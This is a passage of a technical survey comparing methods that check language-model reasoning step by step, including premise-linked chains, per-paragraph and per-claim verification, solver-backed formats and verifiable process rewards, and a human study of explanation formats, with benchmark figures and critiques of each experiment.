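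The researchers also used the checks to discard solutions before a majority vote on the answer. Among school problems where the vote was close, the checks discarded 46% of the solutions with correct answers, and about three-quarters of the discarded solutions contained bad reasoning. These figures imply that, among solutions with correct answers, the checks rejected roughly 21% of the sound ones and caught 75% of the flawed ones. They caught only 41% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers, and the vote became slightly less accurate.

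Two small open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, were poor at checking reasoning even when it was split into separate steps with cited premises. They passed 89% and 84% of sound reasoning but caught only 19% and 29% of flaws. Ling and colleagues then trained them on 2,000 steps that ChatGPT had judged. After training, the models caught 69% and 74% of flaws but passed only 53% and 58% of sound reasoning. The researchers didn't test these models on whole solutions, so the results don't show whether the step-by-step format helped, but it wasn't enough to make the models reliable.

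### Premise links added afterward

Natural Program works only if the reasoner states the premises of each step as it writes. Mukherjee and colleagues instead add premise links to finished solutions, and call the result a premise-augmented reasoning chain (PARC). They tested the method on 607 solutions to school and competition problems, all originally written by Llama 3.1 8B and averaging 7.3 steps. Of these, 203 are correct, 214 reach a wrong answer, and 190 were correct until GPT-4o inserted an error and adjusted the later steps to match.

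For each step, the checker reads the question and the solution so far, and lists the earlier statements the step relies on. A missing premise does more harm than an extra one, because without it the checker may be unable to verify the step. On GSM8K problems, Llama 3.1 70B found 98% of the premises, while Qwen 2.5 7B found 64%. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried asking the models about each pair of steps separately, but this takes far more queries, and the models listed indirect premises as well as direct ones.

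The method then looks for three kinds of fault:

1. Calculation errors. The checker reads the step alone and looks for mistakes in arithmetic or algebra.
2. Logical errors. The checker reads the question, the step and its premises, and decides whether the step follows if the premises are true.
3. Accumulation errors. A program marks a step that passed both checks as an accumulation error if any of its premises is faulty.

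In the argument about Ruth, the logic check should reject step 2, which claims that she entered the archive. The program would then mark steps 3 and 4 without running the checker again.

The baseline also judges one step at a time, with all the earlier steps visible, so the comparison doesn't test whole-solution checking. It has to recognize accumulation errors without the graph rule in the third check. The table gives the percentage of steps that each checker labeled correctly, averaged over solutions. The last two columns cover only the correct MATH solutions, where any verdict other than "correct" is a false alarm.

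| Checker | GSM8K, all earlier steps | GSM8K, premises | MATH, all earlier steps | MATH, premises | Correct MATH solutions, all earlier steps | Correct MATH solutions, premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.9 | 69.7 | 56.3 | 66.0 | 98.1 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6 | 64.5 | 60.2 | 54.9 | 90.6 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 63.6 | 79.4 | 65.1 | 75.6 | 98.0 | 88.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.4 | 81.9 | 69.8 | 75.5 | 96.2 | 77.9 |
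| GPT-4o | 68.5 | 79.8 | 66.5 | 76.5 | 98.6 | 91.8 |

Premises help every model on GSM8K, including the two small ones, but on MATH they make Llama 3.1 8B worse because it raises many more false alarms. Poor premise extraction explains little of this drop, since the model scores only 56.5% on MATH even with the reference premises. Extraction quality also matters little for Qwen 2.5 7B on GSM8K. It misses more than a third of the premises there, yet scores 69.7% with either its own set or the reference set.

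The graph rule makes false alarms more damaging. If the checker wrongly rejects step 2 of a correct solution, the program also marks as wrong every later step that depends on it. In a correct seven-step solution where each step relies on the one before, a false-alarm rate of 17% per step would be enough to lower the share of steps labeled correct to 51%, the figure for Llama 3.1 8B.

The same rule accounts for much of the improvement on faulty solutions. On GSM8K solutions with wrong answers, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rises from 60.9% to 75.3% on native errors and from 12% to 57.5% on accumulation errors. The baseline has to find the original mistake again each time it judges a later step, while the premise method already has the earlier verdicts and only has to follow the links. A baseline could pass its own verdicts along links in the same way, but Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test one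 that did. If the task were only to locate the first error, only the gain on native errors could count.

Mukherjee and colleagues also told the baseline, but not the premise-based checks, to mark a statement as correct unless it found a specific error. Under this instruction, most models passed nearly every step of the correct solutions but missed many errors. Part of the premise-based checks' gain may therefore come from a stricter threshold rather than from the premises.

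The reference labels came from o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. When two of the researchers reviewed 71 samples, they disagreed with its premises in four and its error labels in five. This error rate is reasonably low, but the sample is small. The planted errors also make the method look more effective than it is on natural errors. On GSM8K, premises raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy by 24 points on solutions with planted errors and by 12 points on solutions with natural errors.

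### Separate checks with the earlier text left in

*Graph of Verification*, by Fang, Zhang and colleagues, argues that premise extraction is too fragile for ordinary prose. Their method checks each small inference in tightly structured reasoning against its direct premises, but checks prose a paragraph at a time, with all the earlier paragraphs visible.

They tested the first version on number triangles. A triangle starts with a row of random four-digit numbers. Each new row contains the sum of each pair of neighboring numbers in the row above, until one number remains. Eight starting numbers require 28 additions. A program changed one digit in one sum in about half the triangles. The checker either read the whole triangle, with an instruction to examine every equation, or received each addition in a separate query. The table gives localization F1, multiplied by 100.

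| Checker | 1 addition | 6 additions | 15 additions | 28 additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, whole | 82.3 | 89.5 | 72.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, separate | 97.1 | 89.6 | 84.8 | 70.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, whole | 99.6 | 93.3 | 46.3 | 49.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, separate | 98.7 | 97.9 | 98.1 | 98.1 |

The larger model can evidently add, but it doesn't reliably check 28 additions in one answer. Fang and colleagues report that its written responses appeared to go through the equations one by one but still gave the wrong verdict. With separate queries, its F1 of 98.1 means it passed at least 96% of the correct triangles, which implies a false-alarm rate of no more than about 0.14% per addition. A rate that low would keep false alarms manageable even over fifty steps, but few steps in a real argument are as easy to check as an addition.

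The 7-billion-parameter model scores 15 points higher with the separate-query method even in the column for one addition, where there is nothing to split. Something else about the prompt or the form of the answer must have helped it, and may also explain part of its gain on larger triangles.

Fang and colleagues tested the paragraph version on three of ProcessBench's four collections. This table also gives F1.

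| Checker and collection | Whole solution | PARC | By paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 47.3 | 47.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MATH | 34.6 | 43.3 | 55.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, OlympiadBench | 32.7 | – | 42.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, GSM8K | 59.8 | 70.0 | 78.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, MATH | 49.4 | 66.5 | 72.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, OlympiadBench | 35.9 | – | 65.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, GSM8K | 75.6 | 74.1 | 80.3 |
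| Qwen 2.5 72B, MATH | 60.7 | 66.5 | 75.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, OlympiadBench | 48.9 | – | 62.2 |

Checking by paragraph does best in every row. However, the comparison is not fully controlled, because Fang and colleagues ran only their own method. They took the whole-solution scores from ProcessBench's published results and the PARC scores from the PARC authors' peer-review rebuttal. The solutions are the same, but the prompts and other settings may differ in ways that favor one method.

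PARC's premises raised Qwen 2.5 7B's step accuracy by 15 points on Mukherjee and colleagues' GSM8K solutions. But the same model does no better with PARC than without it on ProcessBench's GSM8K solutions, where only the first error counts and the baseline reads the whole solution at once.

### One-word verdicts on single claims

Separate checks usually take more compute than a single pass. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NCV*, tried to keep that compute low. Their method, Node-wise Consistency Verification, splits each step into single claims, though many steps contain only one. For each claim, the checker reads the problem and all the claims that have already passed, then gives a verdict of at most four tokens. It does this three times and takes the majority verdict.

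The table gives average F1 over all four ProcessBench collections.

| Checker | Whole solution, one answer | Whole solution, majority of eight | Single claims, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.8 | 32.6 | 43.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 45.2 | 49.3 | 61.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 58.5 | 61.2 | 63.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.1 | 58.0 | 58.0 |

The benefit is large for the 32-billion-parameter model, moderate for the smallest and slight or absent for the two largest. It is not entirely clear which version of the method these figures describe. The paper's main results list 69.0 for the 32-billion-parameter model with one-word verdicts, but a later breakdown gives 61.4 for that version and 69.0 for one that reasons in writing before each verdict. The paper gives no such breakdown for the other models.

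For the 32-billion-parameter model, Zhang and colleagues report an average of 28 tokens per solution when the checker gives a one-word verdict on each claim. A single whole-solution answer takes 177 tokens, and eight take 1,619. These counts appear to cover only what the checker writes, but it also has to reread the earlier text for every claim. For a solution of ten equal claims, three rounds of checks involve reading the equivalent of about 16 full solutions, compared with eight for the eight-answer vote. Systems that store their processing of shared text can avoid much of this rereading, but step-by-step checking still saves less computation than the output counts suggest.

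### What the false alarms cost

In theory, checking each step separately should find more errors but also reject more correct solutions. The larger models mostly fit this prediction. The next table shows how the two rates change when a checker switches from whole solutions to separate steps. The last column gives the false-alarm rate per step implied by the new pass rate, assuming the checks are independent.

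| Checker and material | Correct solutions passed | First errors located | Implied false alarms per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, brackets, one-word verdicts | 98% → 79% | 7% → 41% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4, brackets, written reasoning | 98% → 14% | 7% → 44% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, OlympiadBench, by paragraph | 46% → 75% | 25% → 30% | 3.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, OlympiadBench, by paragraph | 90% → 80% | 22% → 55% | 2.5% |
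| Qwen 2.5 72B, OlympiadBench, by paragraph | 89% → 84% | 34% → 49% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, OlympiadBench, by paragraph | 90% → 65% | 31% → 57% | 4.9% |

For Llama 3.3 70B, the trade is expensive. It locates nearly twice as many errors but rejects about a third of the correct solutions.

Most of Qwen 2.5 7B's improvement comes from passing more correct solutions, which is the opposite of what theory predicts. The same happens when it judges single claims. On GSM8K, the share of correct solutions it passes rises from 66% to 86%, while the share of errors it locates rises only from 37% to 39%. A small model that reads a whole solution and has to return a paragraph number often names a paragraph even when nothing is wrong. A yes-or-no question about one paragraph may be easier for it to answer properly. If so, separate checks help this model mainly by reducing false alarms, and it remains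 poor at finding real errors.

A checker that wrongly flags 2.5% of correct steps would pass only 28% of correct fifty-step solutions if its false alarms were independent. It would pass even fewer if steps get harder to judge as a solution goes on. Good results on ProcessBench, whose solutions are much shorter, therefore don't imply good results on long proofs.

### The dispute over how much context to show

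Ling and colleagues found that a checker did better when given only the cited premises, and Mukherjee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for most models. But Fang and colleagues found that leaving all the earlier text visible beat PARC in every comparison they could make. Differences in the material explain only part of this conflict.

Fang and colleagues blame faulty premise extraction, and results on ProcessBench's MATH solutions offer some support. With Qwen 2.5 7B, PARC and checking by paragraph locate almost the same share of errors (41.2% and 41.7%), but PARC passes only 45.6% of correct solutions, compared with 80.7% for checking by paragraph. The difference is almost entirely in false alarms, as one would expect if premises were missing.

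Mukherjee and colleagues' own results suggest otherwise, because replacing a model's premises with reference ones changed most scores by only a point or two. Other features of PARC could produce the same false alarms. It checks calculations without context, so a step that uses a value defined earlier may look wrong. It also runs two checks on each step, and either can lead to a rejection. Scores that different groups produced with different prompts are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

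The three groups also report different effects of extra context on a checker. In Ling and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT rejected more sound steps when it read all the earlier statements. In Mukherjee and colleagues' tests, models with the full context accepted almost everything. The instruction to mark a step as correct by default probably explains some of this difference, so a gain from shorter context in one experiment may not carry over to a checker with different instructions.

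Ling and colleagues' comparison is the cleanest of these because it changes only the context, and it favors short context. But it tests one model from 2023, on premises the reasoner chose to cite. For prose written without citations, the evidence somewhat favors keeping the earlier text, especially for a small checker that can't reliably extract premises.

### Less distraction, smaller questions or more computation

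Ling and colleagues' test shows that irrelevant text can distract a checker. But distraction by earlier text can't fully explain the gains, because both Fang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues got large gains without removing any of it. Their methods hide the later steps, which might otherwise make a mistake look plausible by building on it. None of the five experiments isolates that effect.

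The narrower question is a more plausible explanation for the advantage of step-by-step checking. A whole-solution checker has to keep track of every step and decide which ones to examine most closely, while a checker given one paragraph can't skip it. The number triangles support this explanation, because the larger model could do each addition but failed to check them all together. The size of the pieces seems to matter less. In Fang and colleagues' tests with written reasoning, Qwen 2.5 32B scores 78.9 on GSM8K and 74.0 on MATH when it judges single claims, and 78.1 and 72.7 when it judges paragraphs. In You and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o-mini, narrow questions helped greatly on long traces but not on mathematics solutions.

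More computation could also explain the gains. Zhang and colleagues provide a partial control for this with Qwen 2.5 32B:

| Method | Average F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|
| Whole solution, one answer | 45.2 |
| Whole solution, majority of three | 48.3 |
| Single claims, one one-word verdict each | 54.9 |
| Single claims, majority of three one-word verdicts | 61.4 |
| Single claims, majority of three with written reasoning | 69.0 |

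With the same number of votes, checking single claims beats checking whole solutions by about 10 to 13 points. Extra written reasoning can't explain this gain, because the whole-solution checker writes more: it reasons before it answers, while the claim checker gives only a word or two. But the claim checker makes many more separate judgments and reads much more text, so the comparison doesn't equalize total computation. Voting over eight whole-solution answers comes closer to equalizing it. That vote still falls 12 points short for this model, but it nearly closes the gap for Qwen 2.5 72B and closes it completely for Llama 3.3 70B. For large checkers, asking about the whole solution several times may therefore work about as well as splitting it up.

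Asking the same narrow question many times helps less. When Ling and colleagues raised the number of votes on each step from one to ten on simple addition and subtraction problems, the share of sound reasoning that ChatGPT passed rose from 86% to 92%, but the share of flaws it caught rose only from 38% to 40%. This suggests that it mostly missed the same flaws each time.

The choice of checker can matter more than any of these methods. The small reasoning models that did well on ProcessBench read whole solutions, and even the 7-billion-parameter one scored about 24 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B does when judging single claims. All five experiments used ordinary language models as checkers, which don't reason at length unless prompted, so the results don't show how much separate checks would help a small reasoning model that already works through a solution carefully before answering.

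## Reasoning written as separate steps from the start

Adding premise links to a finished solution changes the check but not the reasoning. A model that has to write in separate steps from the start may reason differently. It may solve more or fewer problems, make different mistakes or write longer solutions, so a better result can come from the reasoner as well as the checker.

### One thought at a time

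*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested Thought-ICS, a method from Meta. Thought-ICS prompts a model for a single observation, calculation or deduction, and stops it at a marker that ends the thought. It then adds the thought to the prompt and repeats the process until the model gives an answer. The model decides where each thought ends, so nobody has to divide the text afterward.

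Eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-OSS families, answered questions from six benchmarks, three on competition mathematics and the others on word problems, common sense and graduate-level science. If the final answer was wrong, the model had to reread its numbered thoughts and name the first one with an error. The system deleted that thought and everything after it, and the model continued from there. For comparison, the same models wrote ordinary chains of thought and quoted the passage where the error occurred.

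If a model names the first error or anything before it, the text before that point is free of errors. Models did this in 60–80% of cases with separate thoughts, depending on the model, and in 30–45% with ordinary chains of thought, where they tended to quote a passage after the first error.

In one physics problem, a model set up an inequality backwards at step 6 but located the error at step 10. It restarted after step 9, with the error still in place, and reached the same wrong answer. It then located the error at step 6, restarted after step 5 and got the answer right. Across the experiment, a restart from error-free text was two to four times as likely to succeed as one from text that still contained the error. The absolute difference was only about five percentage points, because most restarts failed in both cases.

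The 60–80% figure measures how often the text before the step a model named was free of errors, not how often the model named the exact step. A model could score 100% by always naming the first step, because no text comes before it. Larger models mostly named the reference step or one close to it, so naming steps too early doesn't explain their results. Smaller models more often named an error after the first one.

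The reference is uncertain because it comes from three other models (Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini) rather than from people. All three picked the same thought in 51% of cases, and their picks were within one step of each other in 74%. When they disagreed, Samanta and colleagues used the earliest step any of them picked.

The two conditions also differed in that models gave a step number for separated steps but had to quote a passage exactly for ordinary chains of thought. Quoting exactly is harder, and the system couldn't use a quotation that didn't match the text. Only about a third of the cases with ordinary chains of thought had a usable position from both the model and the reference, so the 30–45% figure applies only to a selected group. A fairer test would number the sentences of an ordinary chain of thought and ask for a number. That would show whether models need to write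 one thought at a time or only need labels to point to.

Tyen and colleagues found that GPT-4 located few mistakes in traces that already had marked steps, so marked steps alone probably don't explain the better results here. The models here are also newer, the problems are different and the measure is looser than in that study.

After repeated corrections, seven of the models averaged 67.2% accuracy with separate thoughts and 48.1% with ordinary chains of thought. But Thought-ICS also made more attempts, averaging 8.5 rounds on problems that took more than one round of correction, versus 4.3 for the comparison method. Extra attempts are especially valuable on multiple-choice questions when the system is told whether each answer is right. Eight independent random guesses among four options would include the right one 90% of the time. On GPQA, a four-option science test, Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy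 rose from 20% to 63%, although a majority vote over ten of its answers scored only 23%.

A model can correct its answer without finding its mistake. In one of the paper's examples, a table tennis tournament has twice as many right-handed players as left-handed ones, and the left-handers win 40% more games. The model answered that there were 276 games, with 8 left-handers and 16 right-handers. The left-handers would have to win 161 games, but they would play in only 156. The model missed this and wrote that its first step had confused games won with games played. That step was correct, because every game has one winner and so the two totals are equal. The model started again, tried three left-handers and reached the correct answer of 36 without ruling out 276.

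### Noticing an error and locating it

In those tests, the system started from an answer already known to be wrong. Someone checking new work first has to determine whether it contains an error. Samanta and colleagues also had the models judge their own answers, either once or nine times, with different rules for combining the nine verdicts.

| When the model revises its answer | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers left alone | Correct answers broken | Wrong answers fixed |
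|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its single check finds an error | 68.3% | 66.9% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Any of nine checks does | 94.6% | 30.9% | 21.4% | 8.1% |
| Most of nine checks do | 70.2% | 69.9% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| All nine checks do | 34.7% | 94.6% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

With a single check, the models wrongly flag a third of their correct answers. At the rates at which revision breaks correct answers and fixes wrong ones, it would improve accuracy only if fewer than about 36% of the first answers were correct, but about 52% were. Nine checks don't solve the problem, because a stricter rule catches more errors only by raising more false alarms.

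The figures also show how much the earlier test left out. If a model flags 68% of its wrong answers and then leaves error-free text in 60–80% of those cases, it notices and usefully locates the error in only 41–55% of its wrong answers.

To limit the damage, the researchers had the system return the model's first answer if the model flags a solution but can't name a wrong step, or if it runs out of rounds. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six benchmarks.

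| Model | Ordinary chain of thought | Separate thoughts, first answer | After self-checking | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29% | 25% | 26% | 26% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 42% | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 29% | 31% | 31% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 51% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 49% | 67% | 62% | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 53% | 66% | 64% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% | 59% | 61% | 61% |
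| GPT-OSS-120B | 55% | 72% | 68% | 75% |

For the models that improve most over ordinary chains of thought, nearly all of the improvement comes before any checking. Self-checking adds at most about three points, even with the safeguard. Because these models judged their own work, the results don't show how well a weaker verifier would check the same thoughts.

### Steps that a program can partly check

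A stricter format lets a program make some of the judgments. In *VeryTrace*, the reasoner writes numbered steps with their premises, and a second model translates them into assumptions, calculations, deductions and a conclusion. Before the translation, a separate query extracts the facts and constraints from the problem alone, which makes it harder for the translator to invent facts that make a bad step look valid.

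Take the problem about the man who has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The calculation would look roughly like this:

- Type: compute
- Premises: he has 5 balls; he buys 2 cans; each can holds 3
- Expression: total = balls + cans × balls per can
- Update: total = 11

A program confirms that the step cites only given facts or earlier steps, calculates 5 + 2 × 3 and compares the result with 11. It would always catch a claimed total of 12. But if the step instead added balls + cans + balls per can and claimed a total of 10, it would pass this check, because the arithmetic is right.

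Deductions still depend on a language model. The translator has to name a rule, such as *modus ponens* (from "if A then B" and A, infer B), and fill in its parts. In the argument about Ruth, the given rule is "if someone enters, they sign". Applying *modus ponens* to it requires the premise "Ruth entered", which is the step's conclusion. The format makes this flaw easier to see, but a language model still has to detect it. The translator can also choose an unstructured rule called "direct deduction", which gives the checker less help.

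Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, also leave the logic of each deduction to a program. Their reasoner divides every step into context, explanation and conclusion. For step 2 about Ruth, these would be:

- Context: everyone who enters the archive signs the register; Ruth signed it
- Explanation: none
- Conclusion: Ruth entered the archive

GPT-4o-mini translates the step into formal logic for Z3, a solver that can test whether a set of statements can all be true. The solver receives the context together with the opposite of the conclusion:

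1. For every person x, if x entered, then x signed.
2. Ruth signed.
3. Ruth did not enter.

Ruth could have signed without entering, so these statements don't contradict each other, and the conclusion doesn't follow from the context. But she could also have entered, so the solver can't refute the conclusion either. LogicTrack gives partial credit for an undecided step like this one, because the solver can also fail to decide a valid step.

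The system combines this result with a language model's judgment of whether the premises and explanation are acceptable:

step score = λ × premise score + (1 − λ) × solver score

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose it is 0.5, the language model accepts the premises, and an undecided step gets a solver score of 0.5. Step 2 then scores 0.75, just below LogicTrack's threshold of 0.8, so the reasoner has to rewrite it. If its attempts keep failing, the system uses the highest-scoring one and moves on, so a finished solution can still contain steps that failed the check.

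The reasoner could also get step 2 past the solver by adding the explanation that only people who enter sign the register. The conclusion would then follow, and GPT-4o-mini would have to judge whether the added rule was acceptable. Its instructions are to be lenient and flag only direct conflicts with the given facts. This rule conflicts with none of them, so it might pass. The format would at least have put the missing assumption in writing, where a person could question it.

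### What the programs add

Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight reasoning benchmarks. The table compares ordinary answers from five of the models with answers they wrote under LogicTrack's checks.

| Reasoner | Correct answers | Steps that failed verification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7% → 78.5% | 37.3% → 19.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 68.5% → 70.4% | 38.3% → 25.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81.0% → 81.1% | 62.7% → 54.8% |
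| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66.3% → 70.6% | 47.4% → 30.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% → 56.8% | 41.7% → 18.7% |

Both conditions used the same three-part format, so the gains come from the checks and the chance to rewrite steps, and the comparison doesn't measure the effect of the format. Some of the drop in failed steps is expected, because the system makes the reasoner rewrite steps that don't pass.

A correct step can fail verification. Without the checks, GPT-5-nano answered every question correctly on ProofWriter, a benchmark of artificial rules and facts, yet about a quarter of its steps failed verification. Many of those steps were probably correct.

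The language model's judgment accounts for much of the gain in accuracy. On a set of tax-law questions, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 60% to 71% with the premise score alone, and to 73% with the solver score alone or with both scores. Using both scores also cut the share of steps that failed verification from 33% to 11%, but using the premise score alone didn't reduce it.

*VeryTrace* reports a similar comparison, with Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking as both reasoner and checker. The full system solved 27 of 30 problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, while a version in which a language model did the program's checks solved 25. On the hardest robot-planning tasks, the full system succeeded 82% of the time and the other version 77%. Programs can do little when there is nothing to calculate. They handled 81% of the calculation checks on AIME but only 3% on questions about family relationships.

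When VeryTrace checked other models' solutions to school problems from ProcessBench, it caught 90.3% of the faulty solutions and passed 88.6% of the correct ones. Even if it located the error in every faulty solution it caught, its localization F1 would be about 89, close to the 88 that QwQ-32B-Preview, a smaller and older reasoning model, achieved by reading whole solutions and voting.

### Rewarding steps that pass a check

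Developers can train a model to write steps that pass checks, instead of checking the steps while it answers. *Process supervision* is training that gives feedback on a model's steps as well as its answer. It is *verifiable* when the feedback comes from a check a program can run, rather than from a person's opinion or a learned score.

Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, describe a method of this kind called PRoSFI. Alongside its ordinary prose, the model writes a structured record of each step. Each record contains an identifier, the earlier statements that the step depends on (fewer than five), the rule it uses and its conclusion in formal logic. A prover then tests whether each conclusion follows from the cited statements, so the model doesn't have to write the formal proof itself.

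The reward depends on the answer and the steps:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, every step verified | 1.0 |
| Correct answer, at least one step not verified | 0.3 |
| Wrong answer in the right format | 0.1 |
| Wrong format or other failure | 0 |

The model writes eight solutions to each problem, and training makes it more likely to write solutions like those that score above the group's average. Suppose two of the eight are fully verified, four have the right answer but a bad step, and two have the wrong answer. The average reward is 0.425, so training encourages only the two verified solutions. If every correct answer earned 1.0, the average would be 0.775, and training would encourage the four flawed solutions as strongly as the two verified ones.

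Chen and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 769 artificial logic problems. They counted a solution as sound if its answer was correct and GPT-OSS-120B judged its reasoning valid. The harder set in the table contains new problems more difficult than the training problems.

| Training reward | Correct, hard set | Sound, hard set | Correct, harder set | Sound, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
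| Steps written as full Lean proofs | 92.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% | 10.5% |
| PRoSFI | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

A model rewarded only for its answers usually reached the right answer through unsound reasoning. PRoSFI made the reasoning much sounder without reducing accuracy. It also raised soundness from 48% to 81% on puzzles about eight people who each either always lie or always tell the truth.

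A language model still judges soundness in these results, and it may make mistakes. The prover checks only the formal records, so it would miss any errors in the prose beside them. The task is also unusually favorable because each problem is given in formal language, which leaves the model nothing to translate. The results measure how often the reasoning is sound, not how easily a weak verifier could find the remaining errors.

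Hu and colleagues instead trained models on about 6,000 solutions that had passed LogicTrack's checks, some of which included a rejected step followed by a special marker and a correction. This training raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 55% to 68%, but the share of its steps that failed verification went from 42% to 43%. Mistral 7B's accuracy also improved, but its share of failed steps rose from 38% to 46%. The training evidently made the models better at answering without making their steps easier to verify.

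### What the format costs the reasoner

In the experiment by Samanta and colleagues, writing reasoning as separate thoughts raised first-answer accuracy by an average of 6.5 points, but small models sometimes lost accuracy. Llama 3.2 3B fell from 69% to 59% on common-sense questions and from 48% to 36% on word problems. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 57% to 44% on the word problems.

The largest gains may come more from a larger token allowance than from splitting the reasoning into steps. An ordinary chain of thought could use at most 2,048 tokens, while a model writing separate thoughts could produce up to 100, each with a limit of up to 500 tokens. On AIME, GPT-OSS-120B rose from 24% to 65% and GPT-OSS-20B from 21% to 61%. Both are reasoning models that tend to write at length, so the 2,048-token limit may have cut off many of their ordinary answers. On the common-sense questions, which need much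 less writing, the larger model lost five points and the smaller gained one.

Correcting wrong answers took an average of 2,610 new tokens per problem with separate thoughts and 2,150 with ordinary chains of thought, not counting the first attempt. Results varied widely between models. Llama 3.2 3B used about 11 times as many tokens with separate thoughts, partly because it stopped sooner without them, while GPT-OSS-120B used 46% fewer. In *VeryTrace*, each step adds to the computation needed for checking, and a failed check can lead to a new solution, a new translation and another full round of checks, up to five times.

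Small models also have trouble with the formats. In Thought-ICS, they reliably wrote separate thoughts, but only 47% of all responses to the request for the first error followed the required format. For the rest, the researchers took the last number in the response as the answer, which hardly changed the results. In the LogicTrack experiment, Qwen 2.5 7B got 88% of one set of science questions right but wrote no steps, so the solver had nothing to check.

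More formal languages are even harder for models. When Chen and colleagues trained their model to write complete Lean proofs, it produced a correct answer with every step verified on only 14% of the hard problems and 4% of the harder ones. The proofs that passed were often a single general command that had little to do with the model's prose. None of these experiments measured how much requiring structure reduces the performance of the strongest models of 2026.

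## Experiments with human checkers

The comparisons so far used language models as checkers. People get tired, lose their place and have to remember earlier lines as they read, so a format that helps a model may not help a person. Few experiments have tested this, and most of those measured something other than how well people find errors in reasoning.

### One explanation in four formats

In the most direct test, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) recruited 129 undergraduates at two American universities for *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They excluded four whose pace suggested guessing or distraction. Each of the other 125 read ten explanations of GSM8K school math problems, all in the same format and each four to seven steps long. With no time limit, the students said whether each explanation was correct and, if not, which step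 was wrong.

Chance decided which of four formats a student saw:

- Plain text: ordinary paragraphs, one for each step.
- Stepwise text: one step on the screen at a time, with buttons to move forward and back.
- Pseudo-code: one line of simple program code for each step.
- Graph: a box for each quantity, with arrows leading to the results calculated from it.

For the tennis ball problem, the graph would show premise links as arrows from "2 cans" and "3 balls per can" to "6 new balls", and from "6 new balls" and "5 balls" to "11 balls".

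| Format | Correct verdicts | Wrong step identified | Average time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Stepwise text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Checkers were significantly more accurate on both measures with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text. The evidence is strongest for the graph. For stepwise text, the difference in correct verdicts is barely significant (p = 0.047). The interactive formats did not differ significantly in correct verdicts, and no two formats differed significantly in the time checkers took.

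### What the scores measure

Nine of the ten explanations each student checked contained a planted error, each of a different kind, such as a miscalculation, a missing step or a misread number. A student who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any format. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance, but a balanced test would have needed 18 explanations, and they worried that students would lose concentration.

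The verdicts still give a range for each group's error detection rate. The plain-text group caught 71% of the faulty explanations if everyone in it passed the one correct explanation, and 82% if nobody did. The same calculation gives 84% to 95% for the graph group. The ranges don't overlap, so the graph group must have caught more errors, by anywhere from 2 to 25 percentage points.

Identifying the wrong step is a better measure, because a student who rejects everything still has to choose among four to seven steps. The graph's lead over plain text is also larger on this measure, at 19 points. It's unclear whether the percentages include errors that students missed altogether, but the graph would score higher either way.

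The study provides very little evidence about false alarms. Each student saw one correct explanation, so there were about 31 such judgments per format. If 25 of 31 students accepted the correct explanation, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 91%. A format that made people suspicious of everything could therefore have scored well. Students who kept finding errors may also have started to expect them, whereas someone checking a good model's work would mostly see correct solutions.

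The reported statistics also have problems. The paper gives the same result, H(3) = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for overall differences in verdicts, in locating errors and in time. Three different measurements would almost never produce identical values, so at least two of these are probably copying mistakes. One of the pairwise results for locating errors, U = 300.8, is impossible, because the U statistic counts pairs of participants, with half a point for a tie, and so has to end in .0 or .5. These mistakes are a good reason to want a reanalysis or a replication, though they don't show that the percentages are wrong.

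### What the interfaces changed

Even if the percentages are right, they don't show that premise links help. The plain text already had separate steps, so nobody read a free-form trace. The interactive formats also added several things at once:

- the problem and the explanation side by side
- a short summary of the numbers in the problem
- a consistent color for each quantity
- buttons for moving through the steps

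Any of these could help a person find an error. For instance, a student who had the summary next to the explanation could notice a wrong number in a step without thinking about the logic.

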